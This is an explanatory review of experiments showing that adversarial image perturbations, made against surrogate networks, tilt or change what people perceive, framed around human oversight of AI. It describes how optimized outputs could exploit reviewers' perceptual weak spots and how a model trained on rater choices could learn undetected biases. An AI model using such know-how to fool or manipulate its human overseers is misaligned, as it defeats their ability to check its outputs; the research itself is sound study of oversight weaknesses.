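# Adversarial examples against human perception and what they mean for human oversight

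## Adversarial examples, and how they can be tested on people

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, that an optimization procedure has shaped to cause a mistake. Computer scientists first studied these inputs as a weakness of machine learning. A slight change to the pixels of a photograph could make an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) give a wrong answer with high confidence. Experiments since 2018 have shown that some of these changes also shift what people report seeing. This matters for the supervision of AI because when a person approves or rejects what an AI system produces, the check depends on that person perceiving it accurately. If most reviewers misperceive the same things, a system optimized for their approval could come to produce those things without anyone planning it.

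People review AI outputs at several points. During training, raters compare or score a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. Moderators, journalists and fraud investigators judge whether images, videos or voices are genuine. Users of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, approve or refuse single actions such as running a command or making a payment. Some systems send people only the cases that software cannot classify with confidence. The US standards agency's catalogue of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that sends such cases to security analysts. Researchers identified 100 of 4,600 of these cases as deliberate evasions, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring, apparently without optimization. The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection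 supervisor, has warned that adding a person to an automated decision does not in itself improve the outcome.

### Mistakes, visibility and ground truth

Descriptions of adversarial examples often use human perception as the point of comparison. In the typical case NIST describes, an attacker changes an input too slightly for people to notice, and they still recognize the original class, but the classifier outputs the class the attacker chose. In a well-known example, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change smaller than one step on an ordinary image file's brightness scale.

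Under that definition, nobody could make an adversarial example for people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) argues that the definition rests on two misunderstandings. One is that the change must be invisible. Changing how a person classifies a picture changes what the person perceives, so requiring an imperceptible change would rule out human cases in advance. The changes are also not always as hard to see as their makers suppose. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for checking such claims, used more than 30,000 crowd-sourced ratings of "unrestricted" adversarial examples, which are not limited to small pixel changes. It reports that people easily told these examples from authentic images, although earlier work had described them as imperceptible.

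Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example by the mistake it causes. The other misunderstanding is to count anything that makes a machine disagree with a person. To call a response a mistake, we need a right answer that does not come from the viewer being tested. This is easy for some tasks. Whether a number is prime, for example, doesn't depend on what a hurried person guesses. It is harder for a photograph with an added perturbation, because the image no longer records any real scene and it is unclear what it really shows. The researchers used the label that people had given the clean original and assumed that a small perturbation does not change the true class. They could defend this assumption because viewers with unlimited time generally still named the original class, so in effect those viewers' answers served as the ground truth for testing people in a hurry.

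This solution doesn't work when the viewers being tested are already unhurried, and the paper acknowledges that studying them will require something better than human labels. Many reviewers of AI output are in that position, with no slower, more careful observer to check their answers. The right answer then has to come from a source other than perception, such as a record of how a video was made or what a program does when it runs. Where the judgement is partly moral, somebody must first choose the standard. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) makes this point about unfair outputs, which a reviewer can detect or miss only relative to some stated idea of fairness.

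Some experiments use questions that have no right answer. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, asked people, for example, which of two altered pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. A consistent preference shows that the perturbation influenced viewers, but not that it fooled them.

### How an optimizer finds the change, and how large it may be

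Suppose a classifier gives every image $X$ a probability $P(y \mid X)$ for each class $y$. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a wrong class, $y_{\text{target}}$, and looks for an altered image $X'$ that solves

$$\min_{X'} \; -\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid X') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|X' - X\| \le \epsilon.$$

The difference $X' - X$ is the perturbation, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. The negative logarithm turns a low probability into a large penalty. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 4.6 for a target probability of 1 percent, 0.69 for 50 percent, and almost zero near 100 percent. To lower the penalty, the procedure computes a gradient, which gives the effect on the penalty of making each pixel slightly brighter or darker. It then shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that lowers the penalty, trims any change that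 exceeds the budget, and repeats. An untargeted attack instead lowers the probability of the correct class, and any wrong answer counts as success.

Researchers measure the budget in two main ways. The L-infinity measure is the largest change to any single pixel value. Veerabadran and colleagues describe it as a limit under which no pixel may move more than $\epsilon$ up or down, on a scale from 0 to 255, in any of the three colour channels. The L2 measure combines the changes to all the pixels by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) sets out both, along with a third measure that counts the altered pixels.

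L-infinity and L2 can disagree about which of two changes is larger. Changing one pixel of a 256 by 256 grey image by 100 levels measures 100 on both. Changing every pixel by 2 levels instead has an L-infinity size of only 2 but an L2 length of 512, because there are 65,536 pixels and the square root of 65,536 × 4 is 512. The L2 length of this second change also depends on the image's resolution. At 512 by 512 pixels it is 1,024, while the L-infinity size is still 2. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of the field, gives this independence from resolution as a reason why experimenters often prefer L-infinity.

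Neither number measures what people can see. Elsayed and colleagues observed that a change of a given size can look larger in dark parts of a picture. They also note that the eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so a finely detailed perturbation at the edge of the visual field would have no effect on a viewer. A budget makes experiments comparable, but researchers have to ask viewers whether they notice the change.

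### Reaching a target that nobody can differentiate

The gradient in this procedure can be computed because a neural network is a long chain of known arithmetic operations. Anyone who has the network's parameters can work out how its output depends on each pixel. The same calculation can't be done for a person, because nobody has a list of the brain's connection strengths or a formula that relates light on the retina to the press of a button.

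Attackers who cannot see inside a network can instead give it many slightly different inputs and estimate the gradient from its outputs. According to NIST, recent methods of this kind typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Software can easily handle that many, but it is a lot of work for a volunteer. Participants in the 2018 experiment completed between 140 and 950 trials each, so tuning a single image could take as many trials as one person completes in a whole experiment. People also get tired and sometimes give different answers to the same image.

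Researchers usually get around the problem by relying on transfer, the effect of an adversarial example on a system other than the one it was optimized against. They optimize an image against a surrogate model, a network they can fully inspect, and then show the result to people. Transfer between networks is common, even when their designs or training data differ. It improves when the image is optimized to fool several surrogates at once. Elsayed and colleagues cite earlier work in which an image that fooled five networks was more likely to fool a sixth. They used ten networks and added a layer to the front of each that blurred the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The resulting images succeeded between 57 and 89 percent of the time against two other networks not used in the optimization. When the same perturbations were turned upside down, they changed at most about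 1.5 percent of those networks' answers. The amount of change was the same in both cases, so the images' success depended on how the perturbation fit the picture.

It is less clear whether adversarial examples should transfer from networks to people. Veerabadran and colleagues report a theoretical argument that any classifier, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it makes some errors on noisy or naturally varied images with very many pixels. People do make such errors, but the argument does not imply that they share adversarial examples with networks, and there is reason to expect little overlap. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) traces the weakness of networks to a mismatch with human perception, in which the images a network assigns to a category vary along far more dimensions than the images a person would assign to it. If that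 is right, people would not be fooled by much of what fools a network, so networks are a poor guide to the errors people make.

A failed transfer is therefore hard to interpret. Elsayed and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why unhurried viewers mostly resisted the 2018 images. People with time to look may be more robust, perhaps because the visual cortex has many feedback connections that the surrogates lacked. Or people may still be highly vulnerable, but to images that can't be found using surrogates of this kind. Transfer experiments give only a lower bound on human susceptibility.

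### Measuring the effect on a viewer

Most of the experiments use forced choice, in which participants must pick from a fixed set of options and can't say "I don't know". With two options, a participant who gets nothing from the image will be right half the time, so results are compared with this chance level. With enough choices, the method can detect very slight biases. If a perturbation moves people from 50 to 52 percent, about 2,500 independent choices will put the result two standard errors above chance.

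Veerabadran and colleagues point out that a participant forced to choose between "dog" and "cat" cannot report a third animal, and may switch to "cat" only because the picture now looks less like a dog. A working reviewer can also hesitate, look again or ask a colleague. Forced-choice results are therefore good evidence that an image influences people, but poor estimates of how often a reviewer would make mistakes at work.

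A second technique is to show the image very briefly and then cover it with a mask, a pattern that interrupts further processing. Elsayed and colleagues showed each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten random high-contrast patterns of 20 milliseconds each. They did this partly so that people would make some mistakes, because there is little to measure if participants get every clean image right. They also wanted to make human vision more like the surrogates. Signals first travel forward from the eye through the visual cortex, and feedback then refines the result. A mask is supposed to cut off the feedback but not the forward pass, which most resembles an ordinary image classifier.

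*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (Xie, Singer and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a mask by showing 24 everyday objects to 31 people while recording electrical activity from the scalp. In a two-way choice, participants were right about 79 percent of the time when the mask came 17 milliseconds after the picture, and about 88 percent of the time when it came after 600 milliseconds. With the early mask, brain activity carried less information about the object from about 110 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which fits a loss of feedback. Masks certainly make recognition harder, but it is less clear exactly which processing they remove. *Beyond core object recognition* recounts an older theory in which the mask's signal travels by a faster channel and disrupts the picture's signal on its way in, with no feedback involved.

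Reviewers usually face one item at a time and decide whether something is wrong with it. For tasks of this form psychologists use signal detection theory, which Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains with a memory test for faces. Carried over to review, the idea is that every case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a problem, and that this amount varies from case to case because perception is noisy. Problem cases give more evidence on average, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer flags a case when the evidence passes a threshold, the decision criterion. Two error rates follow. The miss rate is the share of real problems that the reviewer overlooks, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer wrongly flags. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the averages of the two ranges in standard deviations:

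$$d' = z(1 - \text{miss rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve.

Someone who flags more readily will miss less and raise more false alarms, even if their eyesight and skill stay the same. Wixted compares two people with the same sensitivity, 2.0, who score 84 and 74 percent correct. The table treats them as reviewers of 1,000 outputs, ten of them harmful, and adds a third reviewer who leans toward approving.

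| Reviewer | Miss rate | False alarm rate | $d'$ | Harmful outputs missed, of 10 | Harmless outputs flagged, of 990 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 16% | 16% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 158 | 84% |
| Quick to flag | 2% | 50% | 2.0 | 0.2 | 495 | 50% |
| Slow to flag | 50% | 2% | 2.0 | 5 | 20 | 98% |

The reviewer with the highest overall accuracy misses half of the harmful outputs, and a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would score even higher, at 99 percent. Overall accuracy is close to useless when prevalence, the share of cases that contain a problem, is low.

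A miss rate alone can mislead as well. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) discusses people who watch for rare events and catch fewer of them over time. False alarms should rise if the watchers have become less sensitive, and fall if they have only become more reluctant to respond. When false alarms start near zero, the data look alike under both explanations. The difference matters in practice because instructions or incentives can change a person's criterion, meaning how strong a signal they need before responding, whereas poor sensitivity calls for better evidence or a better view of it. Forced choice between two items shown together avoids this problem, because participants pick the item with the stronger signal and need no criterion.

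Langer and colleagues propose signal detection theory as a framework for human oversight of AI, and it works well when errors occur by accident. Its estimates are valid only if the problem cases in a test resemble those the reviewer will meet later. An optimizer breaks that condition, because it can search for the harmful outputs that give a reviewer the least evidence of harm. The balanced reviewer in the table, who misses 16 percent of ordinary problems, might miss nearly all of a set chosen this way, even though the reviewer's ability and criterion haven't changed.

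## Subtle image changes that tilt people's choices

An optimizer can exploit a reviewer's weak spots only if optimized changes affect people at all. In 2018, researchers usually assumed that the perturbations that fool networks do not affect human vision. Elsayed and colleagues pointed out that nobody had tested this thoroughly, and they tested it with pictures of common animals and vegetables.

### Mistakes at a glance

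The researchers took their photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Its 1,000 categories are narrow, such as single breeds of dog, so they merged some into six familiar ones and paired cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, and broccoli with cabbage. They dropped pictures whose colour or brightness revealed the category, such as photographs with a large green lawn, which almost always showed dogs. They also kept only pictures that all ten surrogate networks classified correctly.

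For each picture, the researchers computed a perturbation that would make the networks give the other answer in the pair. To attack ten networks at once, they combined the networks' probabilities for the target class into a single quantity to maximize, the geometric mean. If nine networks give "cat" a probability of 90 percent and the tenth gives it 1 percent, the ordinary average is 81 percent but the geometric mean is only 57 percent. Raising the tenth network's probability therefore increases the geometric mean more than an equal rise in any other network's. A change that moves all ten networks is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them.

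The researchers placed a blurring layer in front of each network and set the amount of blur based on the participants' distance to the screen, the size of the picture and measurements of macaque vision. They also computed the gradients through this layer, so the optimization could not rely on detail too fine for a viewer to see.

Elsayed and colleagues limited each perturbation to 32 brightness levels out of 255, about an eighth of the scale, and every perturbation reached that limit. A change of that size is visible on a screen. They wanted it large enough that it might work on people, but small enough that someone with unlimited time would still name the original object.

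The researchers recruited the 38 participants at their own institute. Participants sat 61 centimetres from the screen and saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by the masks. They had a little over two seconds to answer by pressing one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

Clean pictures were the baseline. If people make more mistakes on the adversarial pictures, the perturbation has had an effect, but any visible noise may have the same effect. The control for this was the same perturbations turned upside down, which had barely affected the networks. If people make more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones, the cause must be how the perturbation fits the picture.

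Even then, an upright perturbation might cover the parts of a dog that distinguish it from a cat, so people would make more errors without seeing anything cat-like. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added a condition in which both answers were wrong. They took a picture of something unrelated, such as an airplane, pushed it towards "cat" or "dog" with a slightly larger budget of 40 levels, and made participants choose between those two words. Hiding parts of an airplane wouldn't lead anyone to prefer "cat" to "dog". If the perturbations had no effect, people would pick the targeted word half the time.

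They picked it more than half the time in all three groups, by a statistically significant margin. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for the vegetables. When a correct answer was available, most participants were less accurate on the adversarial pictures, as these counts from the paper's appendix show.

| Image group | Participants | Less accurate on adversarial than on clean pictures | Less accurate on adversarial than on flipped pictures |
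|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Across all groups, participants did worse on the adversarial pictures than on the flipped ones in 61 of 91 cases (67 percent), compared with about half expected by chance. Some people took part in more than one group, so the 91 cases include repeat participants. The average difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05), the group in which the bias between two wrong answers was strongest. Veerabadran and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the 2018 one, later found that people made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors with upright perturbations than with flipped ones, under conditions designed to bring out mistakes.

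Elsayed and colleagues also sorted the answers from the condition with two wrong options into thirds by speed. The bias was significant among the quickest answers but not among the slower ones. They took quick answers to be confident ones, which would mean that viewers felt surer when the perturbation had worked. Alternatively, people who took longer may have made more use of what the picture really showed. The data do not show which explanation is right. In slides for a talk that September, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) gave p-values between 0.05 and 0.31 for four of the nine combinations of image group and speed, where the bias is therefore hard to distinguish from chance.

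The slides also include the most striking single pictures. Two of seven people called a clean photograph of a dog a cat. All seven did so when it carried the adversarial perturbation, and one of six did when the perturbation was upside down. Four of six hurried viewers called a perturbed picture of a spider a snake, compared with one of four for the clean version. The researchers chose these pictures as examples after the fact, and very few people saw each one, so they illustrate the best cases and are not evidence about typical ones.

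A conference reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the bias arose because dogs and cats look alike in a brief glimpse. Resemblance probably did make errors easier to produce, but it cannot explain the condition in which both answers were wrong, because airplanes pushed towards "dog" looked no more like dogs beforehand than airplanes pushed towards "cat" did. The reviewer also objected that people normally see the world without a time limit, which is a more serious problem for applying the result to human oversight.

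According to the talk, the effect mostly vanishes when people can look for longer. The direct evidence for this was thin. In an email survey, 13 people looked at the altered spider at leisure and none called it a snake. Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog task with about 50 online participants and no time limit. Error rates were 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. The 4.6-point gap is near the low end of the range for hurried viewers, so extra time did not clearly remove the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that obscured detail may explain part of it. That may matter little in practice, since a reviewer who can't make out the telltale part of an image will also get it wrong.

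### Pairs of pictures and no time limit

Asking people to name an object is a poor test of small image changes, because nearly everyone will correctly name a dog in a slightly altered photograph, even if the change biases them slightly towards "cat". In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues therefore showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and left them on the screen until the participant chose one. Because both versions show the same object, even a slight bias can determine the choice.

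This let them use budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, the range common in research on attacking networks. They optimized against six networks and randomly rotated, resized or shifted the picture at each step, because online participants would view it on different screens, from different distances and angles. They kept the blurring layer, which the 2018 team had suspected was important, but found no reliable sign that it strengthened the effect on people.

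Experiments 2, 3 and 4 had 389, 396 and 389 participants. Each person made 96 scored choices, plus eight checks with an obvious answer, such as an unaltered dog beside an unaltered cat. Participants who failed these checks were excluded, and in most of the experiments one failure was enough. Participants were asked to use their own judgement and told that a machine would be doing the same task.

In Experiment 2, both pictures might show a cat. One perturbation raised the networks' confidence in "cat" and the other lowered it. Participants chose which picture looked more cat-like. However, the perturbations might have made the cat clearer or less clear merely by sharpening or blurring the photograph.

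Experiment 3 compared matched changes to the same picture. Participants saw a picture of something other than a cat, perturbed towards "cat", next to the same picture with the perturbation mirrored left to right. This is a stricter control than turning the perturbation upside down, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. People could still have been picking whichever picture looked more damaged. A separate test confirmed that the pictures with unmirrored perturbations looked more distorted, but Veerabadran and colleagues found that participants had not been choosing on that basis.

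Experiment 4 controls for a general preference for sharper or noisier pictures by varying the question. The researchers altered one version of an image towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", then asked for the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Someone with such a preference would choose the same picture under both questions and score 50 percent. The participants' choices changed with the question, in the direction the networks predicted. However, the question is odd when neither picture looks anything like a cat or a truck, and people may have interpreted it in different ways.

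Each design has a weakness that another lacks, but all three gave similar results. Averaged over all four budgets, people chose the predicted picture more often than chance by 3 to 5 percentage points in Experiment 2 and by 5 to 7 points in Experiments 3 and 4 (95 percent intervals). The bias grew with the budget and varied with the target class, but was above chance in all twelve combinations of experiment and class. The researchers found no sign that a few unusual pictures produced the result, or that more conspicuous perturbations worked better.

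With a budget of 2 levels, participants in Experiment 4 chose the predicted picture on about 52 percent of trials. Veerabadran and colleagues gave a comparable choice to a network they had not used to make the images, and it made the predicted choice 85.3 percent of the time. Inattentive participants may explain some of the difference, since they choose at random and pull the average towards 50 percent. The researchers give more weight to differences in how people and networks see. People learn from a far richer world than a set of photographs, use their eyes for much more than naming things, perceive objects in three dimensions, and have feedback connections throughout their visual cortex.

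The networks' responses also only weakly predicted which pictures would sway people most. Across individual pictures, the correlation between the bias in people and the bias in a network not used to make the pictures was 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments. An attacker who ranked candidate pictures by their effect on a network would therefore do only slightly better than chance at finding the ones that sway people most. But some pictures swayed separate groups of participants in the same way. This is more worrying for oversight than the average bias, because a second reviewer gives less protection when the same picture biases both reviewers in the same direction.

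### Why the perturbations carry over

The surrogates in these experiments were mostly convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters and build up larger patterns layer by layer. Their design borrows from the visual cortex, so they might share some of its errors. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this by comparing them with self-attention networks, whose design came from language processing rather than biological vision. These networks cut a picture into patches and pass information between all of them.

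Both kinds of network produced images that swayed people's choices. In a version of Experiment 4, participants chose the predicted picture 51.5 percent of the time when convolutional networks had made the pair and 52.5 percent when self-attention networks had made it, a difference that fell just short of significance. Experiment 5 compared the two kinds directly. The researchers used each kind of network to push the same photograph towards the same class, with a budget of 16 levels, and asked 396 people which result looked more like that class. They chose the self-attention pictures more often, by 10 to 13 percentage points.

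Perturbations from self-attention networks tend to follow the edges of objects, and people were somewhat more likely to choose a picture when its perturbation contained more edges (a correlation of 0.16). The self-attention networks also relied on shape somewhat more than the convolutional ones did, with a shape bias of 46.9 percent against 41.7 percent. People go mainly by shape, which may be why the self-attention networks' perturbations meant more to them. But Experiment 5 didn't reverse the question as Experiment 4 did, so some of the preference could have come from participants simply liking the picture with more visible structure. The checks on brightness and contrast do not exclude that.

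Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that the shared bias can't be due mainly to the network's resemblance to the brain, since the less brain-like design did at least as well. They propose that people and networks have both learned subtle statistical regularities of natural images, involving how edges, textures and shapes tend to occur together rather than just average brightness or contrast. A perturbation that adds a trace of the regularities typical of cats will then bias any system that has learned them. They reached this explanation largely by elimination, since they did not vary those regularities directly. If this explanation is correct, reviewers would share the sensitivity with each other as well as with the networks, because they have all learned to see in roughly the same visual world.

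### What a 52 percent choice rate amounts to

Imagine 10,000 comparisons like those in Experiment 4, at the smallest perturbation budget. If the perturbations did nothing, people would choose the predicted picture about 5,000 times. At 52 percent, they would choose it 5,200 times. The network would choose it 8,530 times. If the choices are independent, chance typically moves the total by about 50 in either direction, so an excess of 200 is four times the usual fluctuation and quite unlikely to be an accident.

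The effect on any one choice is tiny. The 52 percent result could arise, for example, if the perturbation decided one comparison in 25 and people chose at random in the rest. At that rate, a participant who made all 96 choices would pick the predicted picture about 50 times instead of 48, and nobody could tell from those answers that anything had influenced the participant.

The sensitivity measure $d'$ gives another way to see this. In a choice between two pictures the viewer compares two noisy impressions, and the noise in the difference is larger than the noise in either by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. This gives

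$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{proportion of predicted choices}).$$

A rate of 52 percent corresponds to a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 0.07, and the network's 85.3 percent corresponds to about 1.5. Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.0 misses 16 percent of harmful outputs. If a perturbation lowered the evidence of harm in every harmful output by 0.07 on the same scale, the miss rate would rise to about 18 percent. This example only illustrates scale, because no participant was looking for harm and such changes may not affect evidence of harm at all.

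Tilting someone's choice is also different in kind from making them see the wrong thing. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily between two almost identical pictures. They could still see the vase or the omelette. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed single pictures and asked what was in them, people made few errors even at 16 levels. A comparison shows which of two pictures has slightly more of some quality, but not whether either has enough of it to change what a person would call the object.

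Elsayed and Mozer relate the result to a long line of evidence that signals too weak for people to notice can influence their choices. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a test of how visible a different kind of perturbation is, one meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face. Twenty-six volunteers saw original and altered portraits side by side and said which one was altered, or that the two were the same. They were right 35 percent of the time at 4 levels, close to the one in three expected from guessing, and 60.8 percent of the time at 8 levels. The 35 percent may still include some real detection, because every pair contained an altered picture and a volunteer who saw no difference and answered "the same" was marked wrong.

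A reviewer who checks single images for weapons can use everything visible in each image, so a tilt of this size would matter only for images already close to the reviewer's threshold. Comparing two AI outputs is closer to the experiment. When the outputs are almost equally good, a slight pull can settle the choice, and a model trained on many such choices could learn a bias that no single rater would notice. However, none of the participants was rating AI outputs, and most pairs of outputs differ in far more than a few levels of pixel brightness.

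### The result as a warning about manipulation

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein worked on both studies. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023), a short talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, he said that targeted manipulation of people was one of his greatest fears about AI in the medium term. He described losing two hours at a time to Twitter, where a simple algorithm only rearranges existing posts. He didn't think he could resist a system that used his online history to generate video, sound and text for his brain in particular. Adversarial examples allow very precise control of an artificial neural network, and he takes the experiments to suggest that some of this control carries over to the human brain. He concluded that people should worry more about "manipulative superstimuli", meaning artificial stimuli that provoke a stronger reaction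 than anything natural.

He also tried the experiment on his audience, using one pair of images altered by 2 levels. He estimated that about 50 percent more hands went up for the picture that the networks classified as a cat, or roughly 60 percent of the votes. This is a much larger bias than the 2 to 3 percent he reported from the study for changes of the same size. But the study's figures are more reliable, because he tested his audience on only one pair, and the listeners knew the topic of the talk and could see each other's hands.

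The experiments support part of the warning. The researchers chose the direction of the bias in advance, and software produced the images automatically, without any information about the people who would see them. Participants mostly felt that they were guessing, so they could not have protected themselves by noticing the influence. Veerabadran and colleagues add that a weak effect on each person can still be reliable across a population. If millions of people had no preference between two candidates' photographs or two products, a two-point shift in their choices would be valuable to a candidate or seller.

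These studies did not test whether altered images can sway decisions people care about. Participants judging whether an omelette looked like a cat had no reason of their own to prefer either picture. People choosing what to buy or whom to believe usually do have reasons, which could easily outweigh such a faint signal. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues raised the possibility of altering a politician's photograph to make the politician seem more or less trustworthy, and in 2023 Veerabadran and colleagues still listed this as an open question. Their results concern categories of objects and do not show that a perturbation can target an impression such as trustworthiness, or that its influence lasts beyond the moment of choosing.

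These experiments also did not use images made for one individual, which Sohl-Dickstein's scenario depends on. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) comes closer. It reports experiments with images generated near the boundary between two categories, where people's answers vary, including attempts to steer particular participants' choices. The pairs with the highest success rates included bird and monkey, crab and insect, and frog and turtle. Adjusting a network to the whole group's answers raised its accuracy in predicting them by about 4 percent, and adjusting it to an individual's answers added about 2 percent. A system can therefore learn some individual differences, but the gain from doing so was small at this stage.

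That study extends the idea but does not repeat the 2023 experiments. A direct replication by an independent team, with new pictures and a budget of 2 levels, would be valuable because the effect is so small and several of the same people designed both the 2018 and the 2023 studies. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2024) published a correction in January 2024 that dealt with picture credits and missing references and did not change the findings. The case for a real effect currently rests on its consistency across three designs and more than a thousand participants, and on its steady growth as the budget increases.

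Another reason the effect was small is that Veerabadran and colleagues used ordinary classifiers as surrogates and changed each pixel by at most 16 levels. Larger changes made with robust models, which are trained on adversarial examples, have since produced much stronger effects on people.

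## Larger image changes that alter what people see

### Training a network against its own attacks

In ordinary training, a procedure adjusts a network's parameters until the network labels a large set of pictures correctly. Adversarial training builds an attack into that procedure. For each training picture $x$ with correct label $y$, the computer searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that does the most damage within a small budget $\varepsilon$. It then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the network $f_\theta$ gives the right label anyway:

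$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

$L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training pictures. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network against it. Each adjustment changes the network's weaknesses, so the attack has to run again for each new batch of pictures. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) report in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* that such training took about eight days on four data-centre processors.

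Robust models still make mistakes. *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the method brute force because it removes errors one by one from a space of images far too large to cover. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report figures for four of the better robust classifiers. The best labels 79.7 percent of unaltered test pictures correctly, but only 62.3 percent when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4 levels.

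Perturbations made against a standard network usually look like faint noise, but those made against a robust model often look like parts of the target object, a side effect of robust training that is useful for research on people. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses robust classifiers to guide image generation, cites two earlier findings that help explain this. A standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without changing its accuracy, so good accuracy alone does not make them point towards anything a person would recognize. A robust classifier's gradients are more constrained because the attacks used in its training follow them, and they turn out to agree well with human perception.

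Suppose a network can recognize cats in ordinary photographs either by a very fine grain in the fur or by the outline of the ears. An attacker can reverse the grain with a tiny change to the image, so adversarial training penalizes a network that depends on it. Adding or erasing an ear takes a much larger change, which the training does not allow, so the network can safely keep using ears. Anyone who then wants to push this network towards "cat" has to add something like an ear, and people recognize cats by their ears too.

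Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) also attacked the activity of neurons in the primate visual system directly, in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. As Gaziv and colleagues summarize that work, single neurons were about as sensitive to small, well-chosen image changes as the matching units of robust networks, and the networks could predict which changes would work. Robust networks still change their answers when a perturbation is large enough and well aimed. If they resemble primate vision this closely, such perturbations should also change people's answers, and the networks should be able to find them.

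### Nine categories and a fifth of a second

Gaziv and colleagues tested this with nine categories of animal: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They optimized the pictures against four networks, called guide models, which all used the convolutional design ResNet-50. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. From each starting photograph, the researchers made one picture that drove the guide model away from the correct category and towards any other, and eight that each drove it towards a specific other category. They used no data about human viewers to make the pictures and did not guide the optimization by hand.

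The 119 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each picture appeared in the centre of the screen for 200 milliseconds, roughly as long as the eye normally rests on one point of a scene, with no mask before or after it. Participants then chose one of nine labelled buttons, which appeared in random positions, with no time limit. Every session also included ten trials in which participants had to tell a blue circle from a blue triangle. The researchers used mistakes on these trials to estimate each person's lapse rate, meaning how often they answered without looking, and corrected the other scores accordingly. The correction was small because the average lapse rate was 4.9 percent and the median was zero.

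When the model trained at a budget of 3 guided image changes with a budget of 30, about 90 percent of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the changes targeted a specific animal, people chose that animal about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Changes guided by the standard network could be just as large but had little effect in the first test and none in the second.

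The table lists what people reported after changes of this size. The random-noise figures come from the supplement to the published version of the study, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

| Change with an L2 size of up to 30 | What people reported |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 13.4% errors, compared with 11.6% on clean pictures |
| Standard network, away from the original category | Little change |
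| Robust network, away from the original category | About 90% of answers no longer named the original |
| Part-way blend with a real picture of the target | Target chosen no more often than for clean pictures |
| Standard network, towards a target | No targeted effect |
| Robust network, towards a target | About 60% chose the target |

The 90 percent figure slightly overstates the effect, because people also did not name the original category on about 12 percent of clean pictures. The rise is still close to 80 percentage points.

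More robust networks were not always better guides for changing images. The network trained at a budget of 3 disrupted people's answers more than the one trained at 1, and more than the one trained at 10 for a given amount of change. Networks trained with an L-infinity budget were also clearly worse at guiding targeted changes than those trained with an L2 budget. An attacker who chose a surrogate by its robustness score alone could therefore choose a poor one.

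To compare people with networks fairly, Gaziv and colleagues showed the pictures to a second network with the same design and training but different random starting parameters. People needed about twice as much change as this network to be disrupted equally. The researchers therefore treat their results as lower bounds on human sensitivity.

Viewing time made little difference. In a follow-up with a budget of 20, described in the supplement, the disruption measured at 200 milliseconds was still present at 800, and shorter viewing times increased it modestly or not at all. A reviewer who looks at an image for most of a second gets no protection from the extra time, though the follow-up did not test anyone who studied an image for a minute or zoomed in.

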